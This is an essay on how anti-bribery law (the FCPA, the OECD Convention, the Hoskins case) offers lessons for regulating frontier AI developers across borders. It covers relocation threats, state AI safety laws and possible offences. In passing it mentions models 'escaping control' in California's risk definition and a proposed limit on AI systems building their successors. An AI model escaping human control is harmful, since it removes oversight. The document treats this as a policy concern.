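# Reaching AI developers across borders: lessons from international anti-bribery enforcement

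## How bribery abroad became punishable at home, and why AI raises the same problem

Foreign bribery means paying a government official in another country to win business there, such as a contract or a licence. Most states have long punished the bribery of their own officials, but punishing a company at home for bribing another country's officials is newer. The United States was the first to do so, with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977. Most other rich countries followed after signing the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 1997. The Convention came into force in 1999 and now binds 46 parties.

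Governments that want to restrict dangerous AI development face a problem that the people behind anti-bribery laws knew well. A rule binds companies in the country that adopts it, but the conduct can continue in other countries. The history of anti-bribery law offers almost fifty years of evidence about what happens when states try to prevent this, though it cannot settle whether AI rules would work.

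### From Lockheed to the Convention

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) grew out of scandal after Watergate, when Americans looked harder at corporate money. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, found more than 400 US corporations responsible for corrupt payments abroad worth hundreds of millions of dollars (de la Torre, *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, 2016). The chairman of Lockheed, the aircraft maker, told a Senate subcommittee that his company had bribed Indonesian military officers to help sell its jets. *Twenty Years of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (Acorn, 2018) places such payments in a "governance gap" because the home state's ban on bribery did not apply abroad and the host state was often too weak to act.

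Congress acted largely to protect American interests. Friendly governments had come under pressure from their own publics, the Senate worried about the image of American democracy, and the House noted that the damage to competition often fell entirely on the home market. The Act forbids US citizens and companies, and any company with shares on a US exchange, to make corrupt payments to foreign officials to obtain or keep business. It also requires companies on US exchanges to keep accurate books and maintain internal controls, which makes bribes harder to disguise.

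A foreign company with no US listing could keep bribing, and in many countries it could deduct the bribes from its taxes. American companies saw this as a handicap. Congress kept the law anyway, and in 1988 it instructed the executive branch to negotiate similar laws with the main US trading partners in the OECD.

That took almost a decade. The OECD began with non-binding recommendations, and *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention's Necessary Dual Commitments* (Denler, 2022) credits intense American pressure with turning them into a treaty. Corruption scandals elsewhere and the end of the Cold War also helped, as did Transparency International, then a young campaigning organisation, by lobbying European business leaders and governments. All 29 OECD members and five other countries signed the treaty in 1997.

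Each party to the Convention must make it a crime to offer, promise or give an undue advantage to a foreign official for the sake of international business, and must submit to reviews by the other parties in the OECD Working Group on Bribery. Like the FCPA, the Convention covers only the giving side, which kept the task manageable. Acorn cites a Transparency International estimate that the parties account for about two-thirds of world exports and almost 90 per cent of outgoing foreign direct investment, so a few dozen governments could in principle reach most of the companies likely to pay bribes. Enforcement has lagged well behind legislation, and in 2025 the US government paused its own enforcement.

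### Why going first is costly

Suppose companies from states A and B compete in a third country for contracts worth 10 in profit. If neither bribes, or if both do, they split the contracts evenly. If only one bribes, it wins them all. Bribing costs 3. With these invented numbers, each state's choice to forbid or allow bribery by its own companies gives the following payoffs.

| | B forbids | B allows |
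|---|---|---|
| A forbids | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 7 |
| A allows | A gets 7, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by allowing bribery whatever B does. If B bans it, A gets 7 instead of 5, and if B allows it, A gets 2 instead of 0. B has the same payoffs, so both allow bribery and get 2 each, when they would have got 5 each if both had banned it. Economists call this a collective action problem. The table leaves out the people of the third country, who pay for the overpriced jets.

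From 1977 to 1997 the United States was in the top right cell. That position looks irrational in the table because the table omits Congress's reasons for acting, which were to protect the country's image and honest competition at home. For the third country's public, though, the American law alone may have changed little except who paid the minister. This is called displacement, the shift of forbidden conduct to actors or places that a law does not reach.

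An expected fine of more than 2 on every bribe would make bribery unprofitable in both columns, but the effect on B depends on which country collects the fine. If B fines its own company, the money stays in B and the contracts go elsewhere, so B has every reason to pass a law and not enforce it. If A fines B's company, the money leaves B. This difference explains much of the later history of anti-bribery law.

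### The threat to leave

With AI, states compete for the industry itself. A strict state fears losing developers to a permissive one, meaning a state that allows AI development others treat as dangerous, or bans it but does not enforce the ban. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) describes how developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move the work elsewhere, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage.

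Fear of acting alone shapes presidential policy. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported in September that President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI development because he sees it as a contest with China. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had supported a coordinated slowdown, which corresponds to the top left cell of the table, not the top right.

AI developers have also talked about relocating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, threatened in 2023 to leave Europe over its AI rules, then withdrew the threat (Kelly, *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations*). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects other examples. OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go where the rules encourage AI training. Anthropic warned that US developers might have to relocate overseas, though its complaint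 in that passage was about energy supply. In a survey, 43 per cent of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters, but saying so commits them to nothing. Relocation came up less in the bribery debate, where American exporters complained that rivals were taking their contracts. With AI, there is the added worry that the companies themselves might leave.

*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes what can follow as a game in three steps. First, a government decides whether to regulate. Each company then complies, withdraws from the market or evades, which here means only moving the activity to a laxer country while still hoping to sell to customers in the strict one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

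How easily a company can evade a national rule depends on its product. A car maker that moves its factory abroad still has to bring the cars through customs, where the state can seize them. Digital services don't go through customs. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the United States, where it could plead fair use, and showed the results to readers in Europe. It escaped European liability because copyright law is territorial and the copying had happened elsewhere. The paper compares this scanning to AI training. If a country bans training only within its borders, a company can train its model abroad and sell it back into that country.

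States have responded to such moves before. Antitrust authorities in the United States and the EU began prosecuting cartels formed anywhere if they raised prices at home. After a court let Microsoft withhold emails stored in European data centres from the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, and US warrants now reach data that American companies hold in any country. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies anticipate such responses. However, *Red Teaming AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on avoiding the EU's AI Act, argues that openings remain, while noting that some scholars read the Act as an attempt to stop developers from escaping by changing location.

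If several large states extend their laws abroad at once, companies face conflicting duties and lose the economies of scale that come from selling one product everywhere. Lax states also have reasons to stay lax. Ireland, for example, drew technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while its EU neighbours bore much of the burden. In a shorter account of their argument, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI as a possible invitation to move operations to the United States, so the permissive state in an AI case may well be a superpower.

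Abiri thinks the whole threat is overstated. Following the legal scholar Anu Bradford, he argues that Europe lags in technology far more because of shallow capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy than because of digital regulation. China, the supposedly unconstrained rival, has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. He also cites other industries where regulation and growth went together. For example, companies that successfully tested products in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

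Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies that pass a regulator's trial are probably better than those that do not, so the investment figure shows little about the effect of regulation itself. One survey that Abiri cites in discussing AI asked investors about digital assets. He also grants that bad rules do real damage, citing the Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which raised US banks' costs by over $50 billion a year. More importantly, most of his cases involve rules that let a company keep selling once it complies, whereas a ban on training a certain kind of model requires the company to stop. Companies should be most tempted to move when they face a ban of that kind.

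There are better numbers on companies holding products back. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Measured against the US release, companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. The paper tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though the Act's rules on general-purpose models were not yet enforceable. The share delayed or withheld fell over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no public release came late to either market. Moving a laboratory is a much bigger step than delaying a product, and Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government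 would probably block such a move.

### What can actually move

A company's legal seat, staff, model files and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models) can each move without the others, but people who talk of a company "leaving" treat them as one.

The legal seat is the easiest to move, because a company can reincorporate abroad without relocating its engineers. Researchers can also leave one at a time, and Abiri points out that confidentiality agreements, which cover a company's documents and secrets, do not stop them from taking methods and general know-how to their next job. A law tied to the place of incorporation would miss a team that resigned and started a new company in another country.

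Model files hold the numbers that training produces, and anyone with access can copy them. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023 and a family of derivative models followed, while Meta's headquarters stayed where they were. Governments can also regulate access to a model without the developer or the model files moving. In June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using two models, and the company took both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The Commerce Department had lifted the limits by the end of the month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

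Compute is the hardest part of AI development to move. A data centre is the sort of large fixed asset that, by Lancieri and colleagues' reasoning, exposes its owner to seizure, and one Taiwanese company makes most of the relevant chips. But a developer can rent compute from abroad without moving any hardware, as Chinese companies did when US export controls cut off their supply of chips.

### The legal vocabulary

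Suppose a company from state B, with shares listed in state A, bribes a minister in state C. If A applies its own law to what happened in C, it exercises extraterritorial jurisdiction. To do so, A needs a jurisdictional link, often called a hook, such as nationality, a stock listing, an act on A's territory or a sale into A's market. De la Torre distinguishes prescriptive jurisdiction, which concerns whether A's law may cover the conduct, from personal jurisdiction, which concerns whether A's courts may try this particular defendant.

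Even if A wins on both points, its police have no right to search an office in B. To get evidence, A uses mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers material for another's case. To get a suspect, A requests extradition, and B will usually insist on dual criminality, which requires the conduct to be a crime in both states. B may even have a blocking statute, which forbids people or companies to comply with A's extraterritorial rules or requests. Companies that do face charges tend to settle through a non-trial resolution, such as a deferred prosecution agreement, which ends the case without a full trial. If A and B coordinate their settlements with the company over the same or a related scheme, the result is a multijurisdictional resolution.

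### Where the comparison may fail

Bribery at home was already a crime, so the Convention extended an accepted rule across borders. Even that agreement was incomplete. De la Torre observes that what one society considers a gift another considers a bribe, and tax offices once treated bribes as a business expense. The disagreement about AI goes deeper. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. They find that most risk management by developers remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write it into law. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary will reject the payoff table, because it sees the outcome where everyone allows development as the good one.

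Late punishment is also less useful for AI than for bribery. A state can cancel a corrupt contract and confiscate the profit years later, which still takes away much of the gain. But nobody can recall the copies of a leaked model. If the model helps someone build a weapon, a fine five years later would not undo the harm, so the rule has to prevent the act.

Bribery and AI also differ in the number of actors. Any exporter can pay a bribe, and the 400 corporations the SEC found were all in one country. Lancieri and colleagues note that only a few companies have the data and chips to build general-purpose models, although tens of thousands adapt them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are therefore far easier to watch. But the Convention could do some good even with a third of world exports outside it, because each contract won honestly is a gain by itself.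 With the most dangerous kinds of AI, one capable developer in one unwilling state might cancel the benefit for everyone else.

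## Choosing the conduct to forbid

A ban on "corruption" or "dangerous AI development" would be too vague to enforce, so legislators have to name a specific act. The Convention's negotiators chose a narrow one and defined it in Article 1.

A person commits the offence by intentionally offering, promising or giving a foreign public official an undue advantage, in money or any other form. The advantage can pass through a middleman, or go to someone other than the official, such as the official's brother. The briber must want the official to act, or hold back from acting, in an official capacity, and must be trying to obtain or keep business, or gain some other improper advantage, in international business.

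Under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, offering a bribe to a foreign official is enough to commit the offence, so a prosecutor need not show that the official received the money or that the briber won the contract. "Official" includes anyone who performs a public function for a foreign country, such as a manager in a state-owned company. Bribing a private customer's employees is not covered. The treaty avoids the usual term "active bribery" for the payer's crime because sometimes the official pressed the payer for money and was the more active of the two, according to the official commentary reprinted in Pieth, Low and Bonucci's *The OECD Convention on Bribery* (2014).

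The FCPA has much the same elements, but it also covers authorising a payment and extends to foreign political parties and candidates. Both texts exclude small "facilitation" payments, such as a tip to a customs clerk for a stamp the clerk has to give anyway. Neither requires proof that the bribe harmed anyone, and an AI offence meant to prevent harm would also need to apply without proof of harm.

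### Different texts, same result

Each party to the Convention had to adopt measures that achieve the same result, but it did not have to copy the wording of Article 1 into its criminal code or change the basic principles of its legal system. The commentary calls this aim "functional equivalence".

Corporate liability is the standard example of the Convention's flexibility. If a country's law allows only human beings to commit crimes, the Convention lets it impose non-criminal penalties on companies, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Germany fines companies under its law on administrative offences. But the preamble requires states to ratify without exceptions that would undermine equivalence among the parties' measures, so a party could not join and then exempt its arms exporters.

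This flexibility made the treaty easier to join but compliance harder to judge, because nobody can simply check whether a party has passed the agreed text.

### The false entry

The FCPA could have been a disclosure law. In the mid-1970s the SEC offered an amnesty to companies that revealed past payments to foreign officials and adopted internal procedures against bribery. Pieth and colleagues recount that President Ford's administration then proposed requiring companies to disclose their bribes, but that Congress did not pass the bill. President Carter's administration pressed for a criminal ban and accounting duties, and both became law in 1977.

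The accounting duties require a listed company to keep books that record its transactions in reasonable detail, and internal controls that give reasonable assurance that management has authorised its spending.

Suppose a company pays $2 million to a minister's cousin and records the payment as "market research". To prove bribery, prosecutors have to trace the money, tie the cousin to the minister and show what the company wanted in return. Much of the evidence is in a country where the minister may still hold office. Proving the false entry is easier, because prosecutors need only show that nobody did any market research, and the documents that show this are at headquarters. In a civil case, the SEC does not have to show that anyone knew the entry was false, though a criminal case requires knowledge.

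In 2008, the German engineering company Siemens settled with US authorities over bribes in many countries, but the parent company pleaded guilty to accounting and controls violations, not to bribery. Ease of proof was probably not the only reason, since a bribery conviction could have shut Siemens out of public contracts.

Article 8 of the Convention also contains an accounting rule, but it is narrower than the FCPA's. It requires parties to prohibit secret accounts and false entries made to bribe foreign officials or to hide the bribery. The FCPA requires accurate books whatever the purpose of the payment.

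### What AI laws already require

Three American states now have laws for frontier developers. California's was the first and has been in force since January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

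These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made those internal assessments public, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. They also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

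New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template and take effect in January 2027. The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a registration duty, which requires a large developer to file a statement naming its main owners before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Illinois adds yearly audits by an independent third party. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference among the three laws.

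The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 dealt mainly with other parts of the Act, such as the timetable for high-risk uses.

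| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Threshold for the main duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the EU's AI Office |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Outside check | Optional | Optional | Yearly audit from 2028 | Evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
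| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, through a separate directive |

The Illinois deadline comes from a fact sheet by Carahsoft, a software vendor. The EU entries draw on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. It compared nine bills, codes and voluntary commitments on frontier AI and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. CSIS doubts that Europe exported this model. Many of the same companies, academics and campaigners took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic, and the stricter American bills failed while those close to existing industry practice passed.

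Something like functional equivalence has appeared in AI law too. California and New York allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard if it is at least as strict as their own. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would give credit to developers that agree to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. But none of the three state laws forbids training or releasing a dangerous model as such, so they are closer to Ford's failed disclosure bill than to the FCPA's ban on bribery.

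### Candidates for an AI offence

A ban on training above a threshold without required safeguards would address the danger most directly. California's legislature passed a version in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties, and be able to shut a model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the later state bills left out the shutdown requirement.

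A compute threshold is hard to apply. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that legislators have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power that another model used to produce training data. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics in 2024, yet almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are above the threshold. CSIS, using public estimates from May 2026, lists only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ operations. The list does not include Anthropic's Mythos, which had led the White House to consider government review of new models a month earlier. Mythos either fell below the threshold or exceeded it without outsiders being able to tell, and a foreign prosecutor would have to find out which.

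The law could refer to capabilities instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling when developers in a country may build AI above a specified capability level. Such a rule targets the danger more directly, but a model's abilities are hardest to judge while it is still in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a rule triggered by dangerous properties would give developers a reason not to look for them.

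Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a broader plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, give evaluators inside laboratories the same kind of access as employees, and let the government block risky training. Under another principle, which Mowshowitz calls a "speed limit" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The limit is meant to prevent AI systems from taking over the work of building their successors. A waiting period has the advantage of fixed dates, but the forbidden act happens inside the company, and a court would have to decide what counts as "much stronger". The embedded evaluators may therefore matter most to a prosecutor, because they could testify. It is hard to judge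 whether other countries would adopt the plan when the United States has not.

Releasing a model without review is easier to prove, because a public release has a date and witnesses. The review is the weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal to require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release. Under the proposal, the center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. In June 2026 the White House settled for a voluntary scheme. Many other governments would have to build a testing body or trust someone else's. A release offence would also not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, perhaps to build stronger ones.

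An export ban has an equally clear trigger, and the June order that made Anthropic cut off foreign users shows that the US government can act on such a ban. But other states have little reason to punish exports to themselves.

Duties to publish and follow a safety framework already have the widest support. Twenty leading AI companies signed similar voluntary commitments in Seoul in 2024. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state template as the basis of a de facto national standard. Anyone can check whether a framework is on a company's website, but it is harder to establish whether the company follows it, and a vague framework is hard to violate. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it.

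An offence of hiding an incident depends on how the law defines an incident. California and New York count unauthorised access to a model's files, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a model to a server in a permissive state, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading until it had led to death or injury, when a report would be of little use. Legislators could fix this by removing the injury requirement, which many data breach laws don't have.

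Lying about safety is the closest match to making a false accounting entry. Investigators can compare what a developer told the public or a regulator with its test results and internal messages. They still have to show that the statement was materially false, and in California they must overcome the good-faith defence. But they do not have to prove that the model was dangerous, which experts may dispute for years.

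### Regulating the company

The FCPA's accounting duties apply to a company all the time, whether or not it pays a bribe. Ball and Ramakrishnan want AI law to work similarly, by regulating any developer that spends, for example, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, rather than each model that crosses a technical threshold.

Some dangers come from how a company is run rather than from a particular model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm carelessly, fail to vet its staff or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Regulating the company can address these dangers. It also avoids arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one, because the developer can report on all its systems at regular intervals. The duty could apply to the company even when it trains its models in a data centre abroad.

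Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that the few companies at the frontier would find them hard to hide. They concede a bigger weakness, which is that a law for the largest companies will miss smaller developers if dangerous capabilities spread to many of them.

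California's and New York's heaviest duties depend on revenue, so a new laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would escape them. Both states forbid all frontier developers, large or small, to lie about catastrophic risk, but they penalize only the large ones for it. A threshold based on spending would cover the well-funded newcomer. It would also suit a research team that resigns and starts again abroad, if some other link let the state reach the new company.

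### Distillation and dual criminality

Extradition usually requires dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both countries, and courts generally look at the conduct rather than the name each country gives the crime. Under the Convention, parties must treat this requirement as met for bribery that falls under Article 1. The clause does not cover false accounting, so that charge, though easier to prove at home, is less useful for extraditing a suspect.

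AI has no such treaty, and the dispute over distillation shows how hard it is to agree on what to forbid. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

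Distillation is common among developers and not in itself illegal in the United States. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models, but breaking a company's terms is not automatically a crime. An American extradition request based on distillation alone would therefore fail regardless of China's law. New York's legislators considered covering distilled models in the RAISE Act but dropped the idea. CSIS thinks they probably realised that developers could find other ways to make small, powerful models.

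Prosecutors might do better to charge any deception used to get access, such as false identities, because fraud is a crime in both countries. Those charges still would not bring the suspects to an American court, since China does not extradite its own nationals. China also has little reason to agree to a specific ban, which would protect American developers at the expense of Chinese ones, whereas a ban on bribery had some benefit for honest exporters in every country.

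### The best candidate, and the problem with paperwork

Lying about safety is the offence most likely to work across borders. Governments that disagree about the dangers of AI can still object to companies deceiving them, and most already punish some kinds of fraud or false statement. The offence needs an accompanying duty to publish and follow a safety framework, because a company could otherwise avoid lying by staying silent.

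The American state laws would not support extradition because their penalties are civil. In Illinois and New York, only the attorney general can enforce them, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A federal reporting duty would be a better starting point, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime. An international agreement would also have to list the offence as extraditable, since the Convention's extradition clause left out false accounting.

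The main objection is that such an offence would cover bad paperwork but not dangerous models. Amodei has made much of this argument himself. In June he called for moving "beyond transparency" to binding rules (Quartz, 2026). In September he admitted that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). A developer can also avoid awkward results by testing less.

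Outside audits would help with omissions. Illinois will require them from 2028, and DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the auditors. But audit requirements are politically fragile, and California and New York both removed compulsory outside evaluation from their bills before passing them. Auditing a company's compliance with its own framework also does little if the framework is lax.

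The comparison with false accounting fails here. A company that bribed a minister could not record the payment honestly without confessing to a crime, and recording it falsely was also a crime. An AI developer in California could publish an accurate report that its model might help someone build a biological weapon, release the model anyway and still comply with SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release. A record-keeping offence would put AI developers in the same position as the bribing company only if the law also forbade something that an honest record could reveal, such as releasing a model that had failed a required safety test.

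## How US prosecutors gained jurisdiction over bribes paid abroad, and where courts stopped them

Congress limited the FCPA to specific categories of people and companies, all with some connection to the United States. Prosecutors then interpreted those connections very broadly, mostly in settlements with companies that chose to pay rather than fight in court. Few defendants tested the limits in court until Lawrence Hoskins, a British executive, fought his case for nine years.

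### Who is on the list

The Department of Justice (DOJ) prosecutes crimes under the FCPA, and the SEC brings civil cases against listed companies and people who act for them. *A Resource Guide to the U.S. Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, whose second edition came out in 2020, explains how the two agencies interpret the law. The ban on bribery applies to three classes of defendant.

"Issuers" are companies that have securities on a US exchange or must file regular reports with the SEC. A foreign company counts if it lists American Depositary Receipts, which are certificates representing its shares. At the end of 2015, 923 foreign companies were registered with the SEC. A company can stop being an issuer by delisting.

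"Domestic concerns" are US citizens, nationals and residents, and businesses that are organised under US law or have their main place of business there. A Brazilian living in Miami is a domestic concern, and so is the Delaware subsidiary of a Japanese group.

The FCPA covers anyone else only for what they do while on US territory. Congress added this class in 1998 to bring the Act into line with the Convention.

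The Act also covers the officers, directors, employees and agents of issuers and domestic concerns, and stockholders acting on their behalf. These people can be foreigners who have never visited the United States. If an American company hires an agent in Jakarta to carry cash to an official, the agent may commit a US crime without leaving Indonesia.

In 1998 Congress also added jurisdiction based on nationality. Until then, prosecutors had to show that even an American defendant had used the US mails or some "means or instrumentality of interstate commerce", which includes a phone call or bank transfer between the United States and another country. Now an American who plans a bribe in Lagos and pays it there in cash is liable without any such link. The change did not cover foreign issuers, so prosecutors must still show a link of this kind to charge one with bribery. They do not need one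 to charge a foreign issuer under the accounting rules, which apply only to issuers.

### How thin the link can be

DOJ and SEC take the view that an email sent "from, to, or through the United States" involves interstate commerce, as does any use of the US banking system. If a French company listed in New York bribes an official in Angola, one email that passes through a server in Virginia could establish the link to interstate commerce, even if the sender doesn't know where the server is.

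A dollar payment can do the same, even if neither the payer nor the recipient has ever dealt with an American bank. Banks in two other countries often settle a dollar transfer through accounts they hold with banks in New York, a process called clearing.

In the agencies' hypothetical example of a company outside the first two classes, executives of an unlisted European company meet an American partner in New York to plan a bribe for an oil ministry. The European company is liable because it acted on US territory, and the middleman who joins the meeting is liable too.

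Prosecutors have claimed wider jurisdiction in settlements. JGC, a Japanese engineering company, had no US listing and was not a domestic concern when DOJ accused it of bribing Nigerian officials. According to de la Torre, its only ties to the United States were a conspiracy with an American joint-venture partner and transfers between foreign bank accounts that passed through New York. In 2011 JGC signed a deferred prosecution agreement and paid $218 million.

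That agreement shows what JGC would accept to end the case, not what a court would have decided. A company facing heavy criminal penalties, and offered a discount for cooperating, has little reason to spend years disputing jurisdiction. A judge has to approve some settlements, but both sides ask for approval, so nobody argues against the government's theory. According to Skadden's *Second Circuit Curtails Use* (2018), the theories that based jurisdiction on wire transfers and emails were still largely untested in court at that time.

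The existing rulings are mixed. In *United States v. Patel*, a British citizen had allegedly posted a bribe-related agreement from Britain to the United States. Prosecutors argued that sending it there was enough for jurisdiction. The trial judge disagreed and dismissed the charges, because only acts on US territory count under the territorial class. The same reasoning seems to apply to an email sent from London, although the ruling does not bind other courts.

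A US listing has proved a firmer basis for jurisdiction. In 2013 a New York judge let the SEC proceed against executives of a Hungarian telecommunications company accused of bribing Macedonian officials through a Greek intermediary. Everyone involved was foreign, but the company traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and the judge found that the alleged conduct was designed to violate US securities rules. An employer's listing does not expose every foreign executive to an American court, however. Another judge in the same court dismissed the SEC's case against Herbert Steffen, a former Siemens executive, for lack of personal jurisdiction.

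### Hoskins and the power plant

Hoskins was a British citizen on the payroll of the UK subsidiary of Alstom, a French power and transport group. He worked in Paris as senior vice president for Asia, in a department that supported Alstom's businesses around the world. One of those businesses, a Connecticut subsidiary called Alstom Power, wanted a $118 million contract to build a coal-fired power plant at Tarahan in Indonesia.

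The American subsidiary hired Pirooz Sharafi, a consultant in Maryland who was close to a member of the Indonesian parliament, and promised him 3 per cent of the contract price, or about $3.5 million. By 2003 officials at Indonesia's state electricity company doubted that Sharafi would bribe them properly. The conspirators cut his share to 1 per cent and gave the other 2 per cent to a consultant the officials preferred. Hoskins helped find consultants, attended meetings in Jakarta and had his department issue the revised agreements. He emailed and called colleagues in the United States but did not travel there during the scheme.

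A grand jury indicted him in 2013. Prosecutors could not easily place him in any of the three classes, so they argued that he had conspired with the American subsidiary and helped it break the law. This argument works for most crimes. A court can convict a getaway driver as an accomplice to a bank robbery, or of conspiracy to commit it, even though he did not rob the bank himself.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected the argument in August 2018. In *United States v. Hoskins*, Judge Pooler (2018) held that Congress had defined precisely whom prosecutors could charge, and that they could not use conspiracy or accomplice liability to charge anyone else.

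The court gave two reasons, which Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Issues Rare Decision Interpreting the FCPA* (2018) summarises as legislative policy and concern about applying US law abroad. The first drew on *Gebardi v. United States*, a 1932 Supreme Court case. A federal law punished people who transported women across state lines for illicit sex, and prosecutors had charged a woman with conspiring in her own transport. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use conspiracy law to punish her, because Congress knew that the women often agreed to go and had chosen not to punish them. The Second Circuit saw a similar choice in the FCPA's careful list of the people it covers.

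This is the weaker of the two reasons. In a separate opinion in *United States of America v. Pierucci (Hoskins)*, Judge Lynch (2018) agreed with the result but doubted the comparison. Congress presumably meant to leave foreign officials out of the FCPA, since every bribe needs an official to take it. But few bribes need an executive at a foreign parent company to direct them, so Congress may never have thought about someone like Hoskins. Lynch would probably have sided with the prosecutors in a purely domestic case. He agreed with the result because of the principle that courts should not extend an American law abroad further than Congress has clearly said.

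Lynch still disliked the outcome. Prosecutors could charge a junior foreign employee who acted as the American company's agent, while a senior executive who directed that company from its foreign parent might go free. He compared this to punishing the getaway driver and exempting the person who planned the robbery, and he suggested that Congress revisit the law.

### Who controlled Hoskins?

After the 2018 ruling, prosecutors could reach Hoskins under the FCPA only by showing that he had been an agent of the American subsidiary, which would place him in one of the classes the statute lists. They argued this at trial in 2019, and the jury convicted him on eleven of twelve counts, seven under the FCPA and four for money laundering. The trial judge then threw out the seven FCPA convictions for lack of evidence that Hoskins was an agent.

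The Second Circuit upheld the district judge's decision by two votes to one in *United States v. Hoskins* (2022). The FCPA does not define "agent", so both sides accepted the ordinary legal meaning. Under that meaning, the principal must indicate that the agent is to act on its behalf, the agent must accept, and both must understand that the principal is in control.

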